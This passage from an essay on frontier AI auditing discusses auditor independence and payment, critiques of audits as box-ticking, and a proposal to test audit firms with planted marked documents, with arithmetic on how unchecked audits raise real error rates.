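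*Frontier AI Auditing* treats how auditors are paid as an urgent problem. In other fields, regulators start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that specializes in auditing leading AI developers could easily exceed this limit because there are so few of them. With six equally large clients, it would get 17% of its income from each. The paper calls for research on other ways to pay auditors, and at level 3 somebody other than the audited company would have to pay. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors. That would also have prevented X from replacing a critical auditor with one it could expect to be more cautious.

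### Comfort and evidence

Better payment rules would not address Michael Power's criticism of auditing as a ritual that produces comfort. Mökander reports a similar concern that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and creates a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely. For weapons-relevant text, this could lead a regulator to approve a model it would otherwise have examined more carefully.

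Mökander's own view is more favourable: he argues that regular, transparent procedures can help people with competing interests trust one another, even if no audit can remove every risk. The platform audits also count against the strongest version of Power's argument, since auditors who wanted only to reassure people would not have failed 19 of 23 services. But a high failure rate doesn't prove that the auditors checked the right things. The obligation with the most negative conclusions in 2025 was to notify users of decisions on time, which is much easier to check than whether a platform is safe.

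Power also described a "regress of mistrust", which Lam and colleagues discuss. People who don't trust a company ask for an auditor, and if they don't trust the auditor either, they ask for someone to audit the auditor. Lam and colleagues want auditors to publish their criteria and results so that outsiders can judge the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

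A regulator could also limit the regress by hiding a known number of marked documents in a test corpus, asking each audit firm to estimate the total, and publishing the results. Financial audits are harder to test this way because it is difficult to build a realistic company with a known number of false invoices. The test documents could be harmless and on any subject. Firms might try harder on a test than for a paying client, but reporting 800 hidden documents when there were 20,000 would still be a strong reason to doubt a firm's estimates.

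Without such tests, readers should not rely on an auditor's stated risk of error. Suppose an auditor calculates a 5% chance of passing a corpus that is over the limit, but one audit in ten passes every corpus without checking it. The real chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. Reading enough extra documents to reduce the calculated risk from 5% to 1% would lower the real risk only to 10.9%. Halving the number of audits that check nothing would instead lower it to 9.75%, with no extra reading.
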